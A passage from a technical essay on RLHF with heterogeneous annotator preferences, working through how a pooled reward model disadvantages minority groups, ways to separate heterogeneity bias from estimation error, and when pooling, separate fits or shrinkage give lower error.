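*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves this as a lemma and credits a more general result to O'Donoghue (2022). *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the version for a sequence of decisions, where the loss is the penalty strength times the expected sum of the KL divergences at each step. A language model makes one decision per token, so the group's loss adds up over the tokens that the pooled model writes.

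The 80/20 example again has one question with two responses, and the starting model gives each of them half the time:

| β | Pooled policy's probability of A | Minority's own optimum | Minority's loss | Majority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 47.5% | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 63.9% | 26.9% | 0.298 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 75.7% | 11.9% | 0.544 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | under 0.01% | 0.994 | 0.001 |

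The losses are in units of reward, and each group values its preferred response one unit above the other, so at β = 0.1 the minority loses almost all that it could. The majority loses almost nothing, because the pooled reward difference has the right sign for that group and its size matters little when β is small.

At β = 1, the minority's expected reward is 0.370 lower under the pooled policy than under its own. The pooled policy stays closer to the starting model, so its penalty is 0.072 smaller, and the minority's net loss is 0.298.

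In practice, β is small. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. They show that if a share p of people prefer one of two responses, the trained policy's odds of giving that response are the starting odds times (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). An 80% preference at β = 0.1 thus becomes a probability of 99.9999%. In the example, the pooled preference is only 64%, but the same β still gives a probability of 99.7%.

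Slocum and colleagues propose separately weighting the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, in the objective. With that weight at 1 and a uniform starting model, the policy would choose A 64% of the time, and the minority would get its preferred response 36% of the time instead of 0.3%. But a random user would get their own group's preferred response only 58% of the time, compared with 80% under the usual objective at β = 0.1. They found that a weight between the two extremes performed best.

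### How the cost depends on the bias

When β is large, both policies stay close to the starting model, and the exact gap is approximately

Var(r_θ̄ − r_θg)/(2β)

with the variance taken over the starting model's responses. In the example this is 0.308/β for the minority, close to the exact 0.298 at β = 1. The cost therefore grows with the square of the heterogeneity bias and with 1/β, as in the corrected version of Theorem 1.

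Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. They show that the loss from training on a wrong reward is at most the reward's expected squared error divided by β. They apply the bound to estimation error, but it holds for any two rewards, so we can take θ_g as the truth and θ̄ as the wrong reward. For the minority, the bound is 0.62 at β = 1, about twice the exact loss. At β = 0.1 it is 6.2, about six times the exact loss, because the approximation behind it is no longer accurate.

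When β is small, the policy produces the response with the highest pooled reward almost every time. The group's loss then approaches the reward difference between its favourite and that response, whatever the size of the bias. A large bias can cause only a small loss. In the earlier example with opposite favourites A and B and a compromise C worth 0.9 to both groups, the pooled reward difference between A and B is off by one unit for each group. Yet at β = 0.1 the pooled policy chooses C 96% of the time, and each group loses only 0.13.

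The loss also depends on the starting model. Suppose the starting model already gives A 99% of the time in the 80/20 example. The minority's loss then falls from 0.298 to 0.012 at β = 1 and from 0.994 to 0.54 at β = 0.1. The loss falls because the minority's own optimal policy is worse than before, not because the pooled policy suits the minority better. The KL penalty discourages even the minority's optimal policy from moving away from A. A group can therefore have a small alignment gap even when the starting model serves it poorly.

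Since the identity holds for any policy, it also gives the loss from not training at all. In this example, the untrained model is uniform and, at β = 1, falls 0.120 short of each group's optimum. Training on the pooled reward reduces the majority's shortfall to 0.020 but raises the minority's to 0.298, so the minority would be better off without the training. The same is true at β = 0.1, where each group starts with a shortfall of 0.431 and the minority ends with 0.994.

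A real policy is computed from θ̂ rather than θ̄, and the identity still applies. In the sample where 68 of 100 people choose A, θ̂ = 0.754. The minority's loss is 0.366 at β = 1, of which 0.069 is due to estimation error. At β = 0.1 the loss is 0.999, of which 0.005 is due to estimation error. Estimation error matters less at β = 0.1 because the pooled policy already picks A almost every time, so a slightly higher reward for A changes little.

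### The experiments with one reward

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how pooling affects two language models in 2024. The smaller experiment used GPT-2 and the film-review groups, with 80% of the preference data from the majority. The majority preferred whichever text a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and the minority preferred the shorter text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on reviews, fitted one reward function to the combined data and used it to train the model. The resulting texts were very positive but longer than the minority wanted.

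The majority hardly cared about length, so a short, positive text would have suited everyone, and the policy that Chakraborty and colleagues trained to help the worst-off group produced such texts. The pooled optimum also gives some weight to the preference of a minority like this one. With θ = (2, 0) and θ = (0, 2), Gaussian feature differences and an 80/20 mix, it weights conciseness a quarter as much as positive tone. The experiment shows that such a weight can be too small to shorten the texts, though this is a milder problem than a reward with the wrong sign.

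The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and preferences that do conflict. GPT-4 played the annotators. In one dataset, it favoured answers that an elementary school student could understand for one group, and answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand for the other. Chakraborty and colleagues changed the ratio of users between the groups and measured how often the single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column below reweights their results to the mix of users in training:

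| Ratio | Majority | Minority | Average of the two groups | Average at the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

At 10:1, the reward model misranks more than half of the minority's pairs. A developer who tested it on held-out comparisons from the same mix of users would see an accuracy of about 69%, the same as at 1:1, and have no reason to suspect the problem.

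Most of the minority's decline in accuracy happens between 1:1 and 2:1, which is plausible for a measure that counts only correct rankings. When groups disagree about a pair and feel equally strongly, the pooled reward adopts the majority's ranking as soon as one group has more than half the comparisons. Enlarging that group further changes only the size of the reward difference, so the minority's heterogeneity bias would continue to grow after the ranking had flipped.

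Accuracy at 1:1 is well above 50% for both groups, so their preferences can't be complete opposites. If they judged the same pairs and always disagreed, the two accuracies would add up to 100%. They add up to 137%, so the groups would have to agree on at least 37% of the pairs.

The trained policies show the same pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on this dataset and two others, one contrasting concise and detailed answers and the other friendly and unfriendly ones. As the majority-to-minority ratio rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the minority's win rate fell from 52–54% to 45–46%, while the majority's stayed between 52% and 58%. At 10:1, GPT-4 preferred the original model more often than the one trained on the pooled reward for the minority, as in the earlier example where skipping the training would have been better.

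These win rates come from only 50 prompts with one verdict each, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. No single drop is convincing on its own, but the win rate drops in all three datasets. GPT-4 following a one-sentence instruction is also likely to judge more uniformly than a real group of people, which probably makes the groups more distinct than they would be in practice.

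All of these comparisons vary the mix of users but not the amount of data at a given mix. They support the prediction that θ̄ moves away from a group as w_g falls, but they don't test whether the minority's error stops shrinking as n grows. Testing that would require repeated fits at a fixed ratio, say 10:1, on increasing amounts of data. If the minority's accuracy stayed near 0.42 while the variation between repeated fits disappeared, the remaining error would not come from the finite sample.

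## Measuring the two errors separately

That experiment is straightforward when GPT-4 simulates the annotators, because the developer knows which group made each comparison. With human annotators, the developer may have only a list of choices, and very different populations can produce the same list.

### What anonymous comparisons leave open

If each person gives one anonymous judgement on responses A and B, a 64% preference for A could mean that everyone has θ = 0.57, or that 80% of people have θ = +1 and 20% have θ = −1.

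Other pairs might seem to settle the matter, because a mixture of groups usually doesn't follow a single Bradley-Terry model. But compare the 80/20 mixture with a population in which 60% have θ = +1 and 40% are indifferent and pick at random. The 80/20 mixture prefers y₁ with probability

0.8 σ(Δψ) + 0.2 (1 − σ(Δψ)) = 0.2 + 0.6 σ(Δψ)

and the other population with probability 0.6 σ(Δψ) + 0.4 × ½, which is the same number for every Δψ. Unlimited anonymous data on every possible pair can't tell a developer whether a fifth of the people want the opposite of what the rest want or two fifths don't care.

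Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that binary comparisons do not determine the distribution of θ. Their proof uses two equal groups with exactly opposite rewards, whose pooled choices split 50/50 whatever the rewards are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows a similar problem in reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response, where different combinations of the two can imply the same choice probabilities.

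These examples rely on groups that are exact opposites. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that for two Bradley-Terry groups and at least five items, the pooled probabilities on all pairs almost always determine both groups' rewards and their shares. Exactly opposite groups are among the exceptions. The minimum of five is plausible because five items give ten pair probabilities for nine unknowns, while four items give only six probabilities for seven unknowns.

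Without group labels, heterogeneity can be detected only through the misfit of the single Bradley-Terry model, and in practice this misfit is small even when it exists. In the variant of the 80/20 example with two kinds of pair, it was 0.0014 nats per comparison. A developer would need about 2,800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a misfit that small at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting it would not prove that people differ, because weak features also cause misfit.

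### Labels, repeats and a third response

Group labels are the most direct way to resolve the ambiguity. If the developer knows each person's group, one comparison per person is enough, because the choices of a group's members together determine θ_g.

Without labels, a developer can ask the same person the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that two people disagree with each other more often than one person disagrees with themselves, and that the gap between the two rates measures lasting differences between people. If each person's average answer is scored from −1 (always y₂) to +1 (always y₁), the gap is half the variance of these averages. It is zero if everyone has the same probability of choosing y₁.

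A third option is to offer three responses and ask each person to pick the best. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics, proved by Fox and co-authors, that one such choice per person determines the whole distribution of θ when there are unlimited people. The table applies both ideas to three populations that look identical in anonymous comparisons of A and B. In its last column, people choose among responses with feature values 1, 0 and −1.

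| Population | Choose A over B | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Choose the middle of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has θ = 0.57 | 63.9% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 30.0% |
| 60% have θ = 1, 40% indifferent | 63.9% | 46.2% | 43.6% | 28.0% |
| 80% have θ = 1, 20% have θ = −1 | 63.9% | 46.2% | 39.3% | 24.5% |

The middle response does worse in the 80/20 population because each group's favourite is at one end. A developer would need about 400 people to answer the question twice to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the 39.3% in the last row from the 46.2% in the first.

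The theorem on three responses requires that the features vary freely around zero, that the distribution of θ not have very heavy tails, and that people's tastes be unrelated to the responses they see. The last condition is doubtful when people judge answers to their own prompts. Varied features are essential. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), even complete rankings of a fixed set of k items can fail to identify a mixture of (k + 1)/2 or more groups, so two groups may not be identifiable if the three responses are the same every time. InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses contain more information than the theorem requires, but splitting them into separate pairs discards the extra.

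Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one answer per simulated user. Their method sorts users into types while training a model for each type. It predicted the choices of the two opposite types with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when users chose between two options, and with 58.4% accuracy for both types when users chose among three. Training on the true type labels gave 76.0% and 77.3%, so adding a third option improved accuracy much less than knowing the types did.

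Asking each person to judge many different pairs would also work. Chidambaram and colleagues note that a person's θ follows from their choice probabilities if the pairs they judge cover every direction in feature space. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, this takes at least 4,096 pairs per person, and a single answer to each pair shows only which option the person chose, not how likely they were to choose it. Repeats need far fewer answers because they are used to estimate the spread between people rather than each person's θ.

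When few people judge each pair, the estimate of that spread is too low on average. The estimate subtracts the square of the average answer, and noise in that average tends to make its square too large. Saravanan and colleagues calculate this bias exactly. With ten single judgements on a pair in the 80/20 example, the estimated variance between people is on average about two thirds too low, though a simple correction removes this bias. People who remember and repeat their first answer bias the estimate upward.

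When a person's answers to a repeated question vary, the repeats alone can't show whether that person has a weak preference or none. Saravanan and colleagues therefore also let people abstain, which would identify the indifferent 40% in the table's second population. They checked their results only on synthetic data.

### Learning curves

If a developer has group labels, the most general way to separate the two errors is to measure how a group's loss falls as data are added. This method also works for reward models whose features change during training, for which comparing parameters is not meaningful.

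1. Set aside comparisons from group g, made by people whose other comparisons won't be used for training.
2. Fit the pooled reward to samples of increasing size n, keeping the group shares fixed, and record each fit's log-loss on the set-aside comparisons. Average over several samples of each size.
3. Do the same with rewards fitted to group g's comparisons alone.
4. Extrapolate both curves to unlimited n. The difference between the limits is the heterogeneity part of the excess loss, L_g(θ̄) − L_g(θ_g), and the distance of the pooled curve from its own limit is the estimation part.

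For the minority in the 80/20 example, the pooled curve is approximately 0.865 + 0.72/n and the group's own curve is approximately 0.582 + 0.50/n. At n = 100, both are within 0.01 of their limits, which differ by 0.283, compared with only 0.019 for the majority.

Both fits should predict the same held-out comparisons, because much of the noise then cancels. If the limits are known, about 50 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the minority's difference, and about 800 give the same chance of detecting the majority's.

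Extrapolation is the weak point because it depends on how fast the loss is assumed to approach its limit. When the loss approaches its limit like 1/n, as it does for fixed features, a drop of δ between n and 2n means that the loss at 2n is still δ above the limit. If a large network's loss approaches its limit like 1/√n instead, the remaining gap is 2.4δ. A developer who can't tell which rate applies should report both estimated limits, or collect data until δ is small enough not to matter.

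The number of people has to grow with n, because more comparisons from the same people would make the pooled curve converge to the wrong limit.

### A noise-corrected distance

When the features are fixed, a developer can compare the fitted parameters directly. Two independently fitted groups will differ even if their tastes are identical, because each estimate has its own sampling error. With V_g for the sampling variance of θ̂_g, the estimate from group g alone, and a single feature,

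E[(θ̂_g − θ̂_h)²] ≈ (θ_g − θ_h)² + V_g + V_h

This suggests the following procedure:

1. Fit θ̂_g and θ̂_h separately.
2. Estimate V_g and V_h, allowing for several comparisons by one person.
3. Square the gap between the estimates and subtract V_g + V_h.
4. If the result is negative, report that the data show no difference beyond noise.

In the 80/20 example with n = 1,000 comparisons, 800 come from the majority and 200 from the minority. The standard errors of the two estimates are 0.08 and 0.16, so the gap between them has a standard error of 0.18. An observed gap of 2 is 11 standard errors from zero, and the correction only reduces its square from 4 to 3.97.

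At n = 20 the minority supplies only four comparisons, and the standard error of the gap is 1.26. A gap of 2 is then 1.6 standard errors and could easily be noise. Even 1.26 understates the uncertainty, because in 29% of samples all four minority members choose the same response and their fitted parameter is infinite.

| Comparisons (majority + minority) | Standard error of the gap | Average squared gap if both groups have θ = 1 | Average squared gap if θ = ±1 |
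|---|---|---|---|
| 16 + 4 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 5.59 |
| 80 + 20 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 4.32 |
| 800 + 200 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 4.03 |

An uncorrected gap therefore overstates heterogeneity most in small groups, where a developer may be most inclined to look for it. The overstatement also grows with the number of features, d. If the gap is measured as a difference in reward on the compared pairs, the error in each group's estimate adds at least 4d/n_g to the squared gap, where n_g is the group's number of comparisons. Two groups with identical preferences, 10,000 comparisons each and LLaMA 7B's features would appear to differ by about 1.8 units of reward on a typical pair.

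Meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, uses the same correction for more than two groups. Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances of the estimates from their weighted mean θ̃, each divided by its own sampling variance:

Q = Σ_g (θ̂_g − θ̃)²/V_g, with weights 1/V_g in the mean

If all G groups share one parameter, Q averages G − 1. The amount by which Q exceeds G − 1, suitably rescaled, estimates τ², the variance of the true parameters across groups. With two groups, the usual estimate of τ² is half the corrected squared gap. In the example, Q is 126 and the estimate of τ² is 1.98 at n = 1,000, while Q is 2.5 at n = 20.

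To estimate the heterogeneity bias, θ̄ − θ_g, rather than the gap between two groups, we replace θ̂_h with the pooled estimate θ̂. The variances no longer add, because the pooled data include the group's own comparisons, which makes the two estimates positively correlated. For the majority at n = 1,000, adding the variances gives 0.0101, but the difference between the two estimates has a variance of only 0.0014. A bootstrap avoids the algebra by drawing people at random with replacement, refitting both parameters each time and measuring how much their difference varies.

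### A likelihood-ratio test

A likelihood-ratio test asks whether separate parameters predict the choices better than one parameter by more than chance allows.

1. Fit one parameter to all n comparisons and record the total log-loss.
2. Fit one parameter per group and record the sum of the groups' total log-losses.
3. Double the reduction in loss. Call the result LR.
4. Compare LR with a chi-square distribution with (G − 1)d degrees of freedom, the number of extra parameters.

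With two groups and one feature, an LR above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the observed shares in the 80/20 example equal the true probabilities, LR is 144 at n = 1,000 but only 2.9 at n = 20. About 55 comparisons give an 80% chance of a significant result. In the variant with two kinds of pair, about 20 comparisons are enough, while detecting the misfit without group labels takes 2,800.

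With a large enough n, the test will reject a difference too small to matter. Dividing by 2n turns LR into a size, after subtracting what chance alone would contribute:

(LR − (G − 1)d)/(2n)

This estimates the disagreement in nats per comparison, which is 0.072 in the 80/20 example.

The chi-square distribution is reliable only if every group provides many times more comparisons than there are features. A developer with thousands of features can instead keep the pooled reward fixed and test whether groups need different weights on a few additional features, such as length or tone. The groups should also judge the same pairs. Otherwise, if the features can't fully represent what people want, the best-fitting weights can differ between groups that agree, as in the earlier example of people who all wanted 200 words.

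### Correlated answers and the wrong labels

Both the distance and the test give wrong results if a developer treats one person's comparisons as independent. Suppose 100 people from the 80/20 population make 100 comparisons each, and the developer splits the people into two halves by a coin toss. The halves will usually contain slightly different numbers of minority members, so the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 0.165. The formula for 10,000 independent comparisons gives 0.042, and a test based on it would find a "significant" difference in 62% of such splits.

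Shuffling the group labels fixes this, as long as each person's comparisons stay together. The developer recomputes LR for many shuffles and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the code they write, similarly resamples whole programming problems when it tests differences in Bradley-Terry strength, because results on the same problem are correlated.

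A valid test can detect a difference between groups that capture little of the real disagreement. Suppose age is the only label available, the two age groups are equally large, and 30% of younger people and 10% of older people have the minority taste. The group optima are then 0.37 and 0.78, and the disagreement between the age groups is 0.0046 nats. With 10,000 independent comparisons, LR is over 90, which is strong evidence that the age groups differ. Yet they account for only about a fifteenth of the real disagreement of 0.072 nats, and a developer would mistake the rest for label noise.

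Grouping people by their own answers avoids this but introduces another error. Suppose 100 people all have θ = 0.57 and each makes ten comparisons. Dividing them into those who chose A more often and those who chose it less often produces two groups whose fitted parameters differ by about 1.1, entirely by chance. The difference disappears on new comparisons from the same people, so learned groups have to be tested on comparisons that weren't used to form them.

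### Measurements on real annotators

Published measurements rarely include everything these procedures need. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and pairs of them agreed only 56.0% of the time. As with InstructGPT's labelers, the agreement rate doesn't separate noise from differences in taste.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistent people's preferences were over time. Participants compared ChatGPT-style answers to their own past queries, written with and without personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one response much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better.

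People who pick their favourite 80% of the time would give the same answer 68% of the time when asked again, so within-person noise may be considerable. The self-agreement rate is imprecise because there were only ten participants, and it counts a change to "about the same" as a disagreement. It also can't be compared with agreement rates from other tasks. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other more often than these participants agreed with themselves, but this shows only that the tasks differed.

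The largest noise-corrected measurement is in *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), which uses the 0–100 ratings that 1,394 people gave to model answers in PRISM. Raj fitted each person's ratings as a straight-line function of a shared reward, with a slope and offset for each person. To estimate the true spread between people, Raj subtracted the slopes' average sampling variance from their variance and set any negative result to zero. This is the noise-corrected distance with each person treated as a group. Raj found that real differences between people accounted for most of the spread in slopes, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6.

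The typical error on held-out ratings also fell, from 25.5 points with one line for everybody to 23.7 with a line for each person. It fell to 23.3 when Raj pulled each person's line towards the average according to how noisy it was, an overall reduction of 8.6%. But personal offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and personal slopes alone by only 0.7%. An offset reflects how generous someone is with points, so it shifts both ratings in a pair equally and cancels when they are compared. Most of this heterogeneity would therefore cause no bias in a Bradley-Terry reward.

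The slopes resemble the personal multipliers that Liu and colleagues describe, which leave rankings unchanged. Only one of the 1,394 people had a negative slope after the adjustment. Since everyone's line used the same reward, the method could detect a person whose preferences reversed that reward's ranking but not, for example, a person who cares less about accuracy and more about tone. PRISM's ratings therefore show that people use the scale differently, but not how much their tastes differ.

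In Raj's data, of age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency, only gender had a detectable relation to people's lines after correcting for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. A developer who compared demographic groups would have missed nearly all the variation between individuals. Normal-theory formulas like Raj's may not transfer to comparisons. On MultiPref, a dataset of graded preferences, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement from personal fits, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

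In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether such variation reflects preferences at all. People often answer without having an opinion, and may form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In their analysis of PRISM and of PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Inconsistent annotators thus did more than add noise around a common view, so whether to include them is partly a decision about where θ̄ should lie.

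Asking the same question repeatedly would identify answers that don't reflect an opinion, but it would miss some misunderstandings. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. That person would pass any consistency test, and groups that read the word differently would have different optima, but clearer instructions might remove the difference.

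In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, a small study from January 2026, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha looked for groups among 21 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the language model GPT-Neo-1.3B along with a list of 16 numbers for each worker, then used the lists to sort the workers into two clusters. Finally, they trained one reward model for each cluster and one for all the workers, using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. The pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the cluster models 53.2% and 52.7%.

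These gains of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points are weak evidence of heterogeneity. Shashidhar and colleagues give no error bars, and even with 10,000 test comparisons, an accuracy near 52% has a standard error of half a percentage point. The pooled figure also covers all 21 workers, so it doesn't show how well the pooled model did on each cluster, and one cluster may have had easier pairs. All three models were barely better than guessing, so they had learned too little about anyone's preferences for a comparison of their accuracies to show much about how those preferences differ.

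The clusters may be due to chance. When Shashidhar and colleagues represented each worker with eight numbers, the most similar pair they list had a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 means that two lists point in the same direction). 21 lists of eight random numbers form 210 pairs, and on average one of them would reach 0.80. With 16 numbers per worker, as in the clustering they used for the reward models, the highest similarity they list is 0.45, which about seven random pairs would exceed. Training separate models on random clusters of the same size would show whether the grouping matters.

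Opinion polls provide clearer labels, but the annotators are simulated. Chidambaram and colleagues generated choices from national poll results in four countries and trained models on 48,000 comparisons. Models trained with country labels were more accurate than the pooled model for Britain (70.3% against 68.1%), Indonesia (74.0% against 73.2%) and Pakistan (77.9% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Mexico (73.8% against 75.4%).

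For each comparison, the simulated annotator drew an answer from the country's poll and then chose another option at random to reject. Many comparisons therefore paired a popular answer with one that few people in any country would choose. These pairs add to n but reveal little about where the countries disagree, so the small differences do not mean that the four countries hold similar views.

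## When pooling still beats separate rewards

Even when two groups differ, a reward fitted to one group alone can predict that group's choices worse than the pooled reward does, because it learns from fewer comparisons. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off in which separate rewards avoid the bias from mixing different preferences but have higher variance. Splitting the error at θ̄ shows when each approach has the lower error.

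### The break-even point

Suppose group g supplies n_g of the n comparisons, and the d features are scaled so that each feature's difference between two responses has unit variance. Let v/n be the variance of each fitted parameter after n comparisons. In a Bradley-Terry fit, v is roughly 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is a typical choice probability. If people choose their favourite 72% of the time, v is about 5.

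A reward fitted only to the group's own comparisons has no heterogeneity bias, so its mean squared error is

E‖θ̂_g − θ_g‖² ≈ vd/n_g

The pooled reward uses all n comparisons but has a squared bias of b² = ‖θ̄ − θ_g‖²:

E‖θ̂ − θ_g‖² ≈ b² + vd/n

The two errors are equal when

n_g = vd(1 − w_g)/b²

Below this number pooling is better for the group, and above it a separate fit is better.

If d = 100 and v = 5, consider a group with 10% of the comparisons and a squared bias of 0.2 under pooling. At n = 10,000, the group has 1,000 comparisons. A separate fit has an error of 0.50 and the pooled fit has an error of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, so pooling is more accurate. At n = 100,000, the separate fit has an error of 0.05 and the pooled fit has an error of 0.205. The two errors are equal at n = 22,500, when the group has 2,250 comparisons.

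The other 90% face the same choice. If there are only two groups and their losses have the same curvature, each group's bias is the distance between the optima, Δ, times the other group's share. The majority's squared bias is then only 0.0025, but its own fit is also nine times as precise as the minority's. Both groups break even at the same total,

n = vd/(w_g(1 − w_g)Δ²)

which doesn't change if the two shares swap places.

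| Comparisons (n) | Minority, pooled | Minority, separate | Majority, pooled | Majority, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| 22,500 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 0.205 | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The minority has much more at stake. Splitting the data at n = 10,000 doubles its error and raises the majority's by 6%.

A developer who estimates Δ² without correcting for sampling noise will switch to separate rewards too early. The true squared distance between the optima is 0.25, but at n = 10,000 the squared distance between the fitted parameters averages 0.80. Using the larger figure lowers the estimated break-even point to about 6,900 comparisons. The developer would then conclude that 10,000 comparisons are enough for separate fits, although pooling has half the error for the minority.

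The break-even point also grows in proportion to the number of features, even if the groups disagree about only one of them. Suppose two groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population, have opposite preferences (±1) on one feature and agree on the other 4,095 features of LLaMA 7B. The formula gives a break-even point of 32,000 comparisons, 6,400 of them from the minority. The real number is higher, because 6,400 is fewer than two comparisons per feature, and with so few a finite separate fit almost never exists.

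Up to that point, the pooled reward has the smaller total error for the minority, but it has the wrong sign on the only feature the groups disagree on. If the developer knew which feature this was and gave each group its own weight on it, the same formula with d = 1 would favour the extra weight after about eight comparisons. Eight is too few for the formula to be accurate, but the difference from 32,000 is real. Most methods between full pooling and separate rewards try to find a small set of parameters like this one to learn separately for each group.

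The calculation assumes that each comparison comes from a different person. If a few people each give many comparisons, the pooled variance falls more slowly and pooling loses some of its advantage.

### The minimax alternative

*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a cleverer method could gain, in the worst case, over choosing the better of the two fits. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, hold their own data and train a model together. The paper studies FedAvg (McMahan and colleagues, 2017), which corresponds to the pooled fit, and purely local training, which corresponds to separate fits. Each client corresponds to one user group.

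They measure heterogeneity by the spread of the group optima around their weighted average:

R² = Σ_g w_g ‖θ_g − θ_avg‖², where θ_avg = Σ_h w_h θ_h

With G groups of similar size, they prove that no method can guarantee an average squared error below a constant times

min(dG/n, R²) + d/n

Among populations with heterogeneity R, a minimax bound of this kind applies to the least favourable one. Chen and colleagues build theirs from logistic regressions, which is useful here because a Bradley-Terry fit is a logistic regression.

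The term d/n is the error that remains when all groups are identical. The other term comes from populations in which each entry of each θ_g is shifted slightly up or down at random. If the shifts are small enough, a group's own comparisons can't reliably reveal their directions, and other groups' comparisons don't help because the shifts are independent across groups.

Pooling has an error of order R² + d/n, and separate fitting has one of order dG/n. Pooling therefore achieves the best possible rate when R² is below about dG/n, and separate fitting does when R² is above it. Chen and colleagues usually write this threshold as the number of clients divided by the number of samples, leaving out d.

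Averaging the earlier formulas over the groups shows that pooling and separate fitting break even exactly when R² = (G − 1)vd/n, which has the same order as the minimax threshold. In the two-group example, R² is 0.022. The break-even value is 0.05 at n = 10,000, so pooling is better, and 0.005 at n = 100,000, so separate fitting is better.

If every person counts as a group and gives m comparisons, the threshold dG/n becomes d/m, which does not depend on the number of people. Recruiting more people makes the pooled fit more precise but does not lower the threshold at which personal rewards become worthwhile. To lower it, each person has to make more comparisons.

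The theorem requires a bounded parameter space and a loss whose curvature stays between two positive limits. Its lower bound also requires the groups to have similar amounts of data. The theorem holds only up to constant factors, some of which are large. In the guarantee for an individual group under pooling, R² is multiplied by a factor that includes 1/μ², where μ is the smallest curvature the loss can have. For rewards that can differ by up to 4, μ is about 1/57, so 1/μ² is over 3,000. The theorem therefore gives the order of the threshold, but a developer can't use it to decide between 10,000 and 50,000 comparisons.

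A guarantee on average performance can also leave one group badly served. Chen and colleagues point out that a bound on the average excess loss limits one group's excess loss only to that bound divided by the group's share of the data. For a group with a tenth of the data, the limit is ten times the average bound.

They suggest running both fits and keeping the one with the lower test error, which doesn't require knowing R. In the example at n = 10,000, the separate fit's expected log-loss is 0.025 higher for the minority. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 1,600 held-out comparisons from that group, but the group supplies only 1,000 comparisons for training. When the test can't distinguish the two fits, choosing the wrong one usually does little harm.

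### Shrinking toward the pooled fit

The natural compromise is a mixture of the two estimates,

θ̂ + λ(θ̂_g − θ̂)

with λ between 0 (pooling) and 1 (a separate fit). Write V = vd/n_g for the variance of the separate fit and P = vd/n for that of the pooled fit. If comparisons from all groups are equally informative, the difference θ̂_g − θ̂ is uncorrelated with the sampling error of θ̂, and the mixture's mean squared error is

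(1 − λ)²b² + λ²(V − P) + P

Raising λ reduces the heterogeneity bias and increases the estimation error. The best value is

λ = b²/(b² + V − P)

| Comparisons (n) | Pooled | Separate | Best mixture | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.31 |
| 22,500 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.122 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.205 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.82 |

The mixture has a lower error than both fits at every sample size. The improvement is largest at the break-even point, where the mixture almost halves the error. It can't reduce the error by more than half, because the part of the error that depends on λ is always at least half of the smaller of b² and V − P. The table is therefore consistent with the minimax result, which holds only up to constant factors.

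The denominator in λ is the average squared distance between θ̂_g and θ̂, so the formula keeps the fraction of the observed distance that isn't noise. At n = 10,000 the squared distance averages 0.65, of which 0.45 is noise, so λ = 0.20/0.65 = 0.31. Raj's adjustment of people's rating lines in PRISM used the same principle.

For models without a formula for V, developers can add a penalty to the group's loss that grows with the squared distance from a common parameter. As the penalty gets stronger, the estimates move from separate fits to pooling. Chen and colleagues analyse one such method, FedProx. Their guarantee for it is worse than the minimax rate when heterogeneity is below the threshold. If R² is a hundredth of the threshold, the heterogeneity term in the guarantee is ten times as large as it is for pooling. They suspect this gap comes from their proof, which doesn't allow an arbitrarily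 strong penalty, and conjecture that the method itself is optimal. The calculation above supports this conjecture in a simple case, because a well-chosen λ never does worse than pooling or separate fits.

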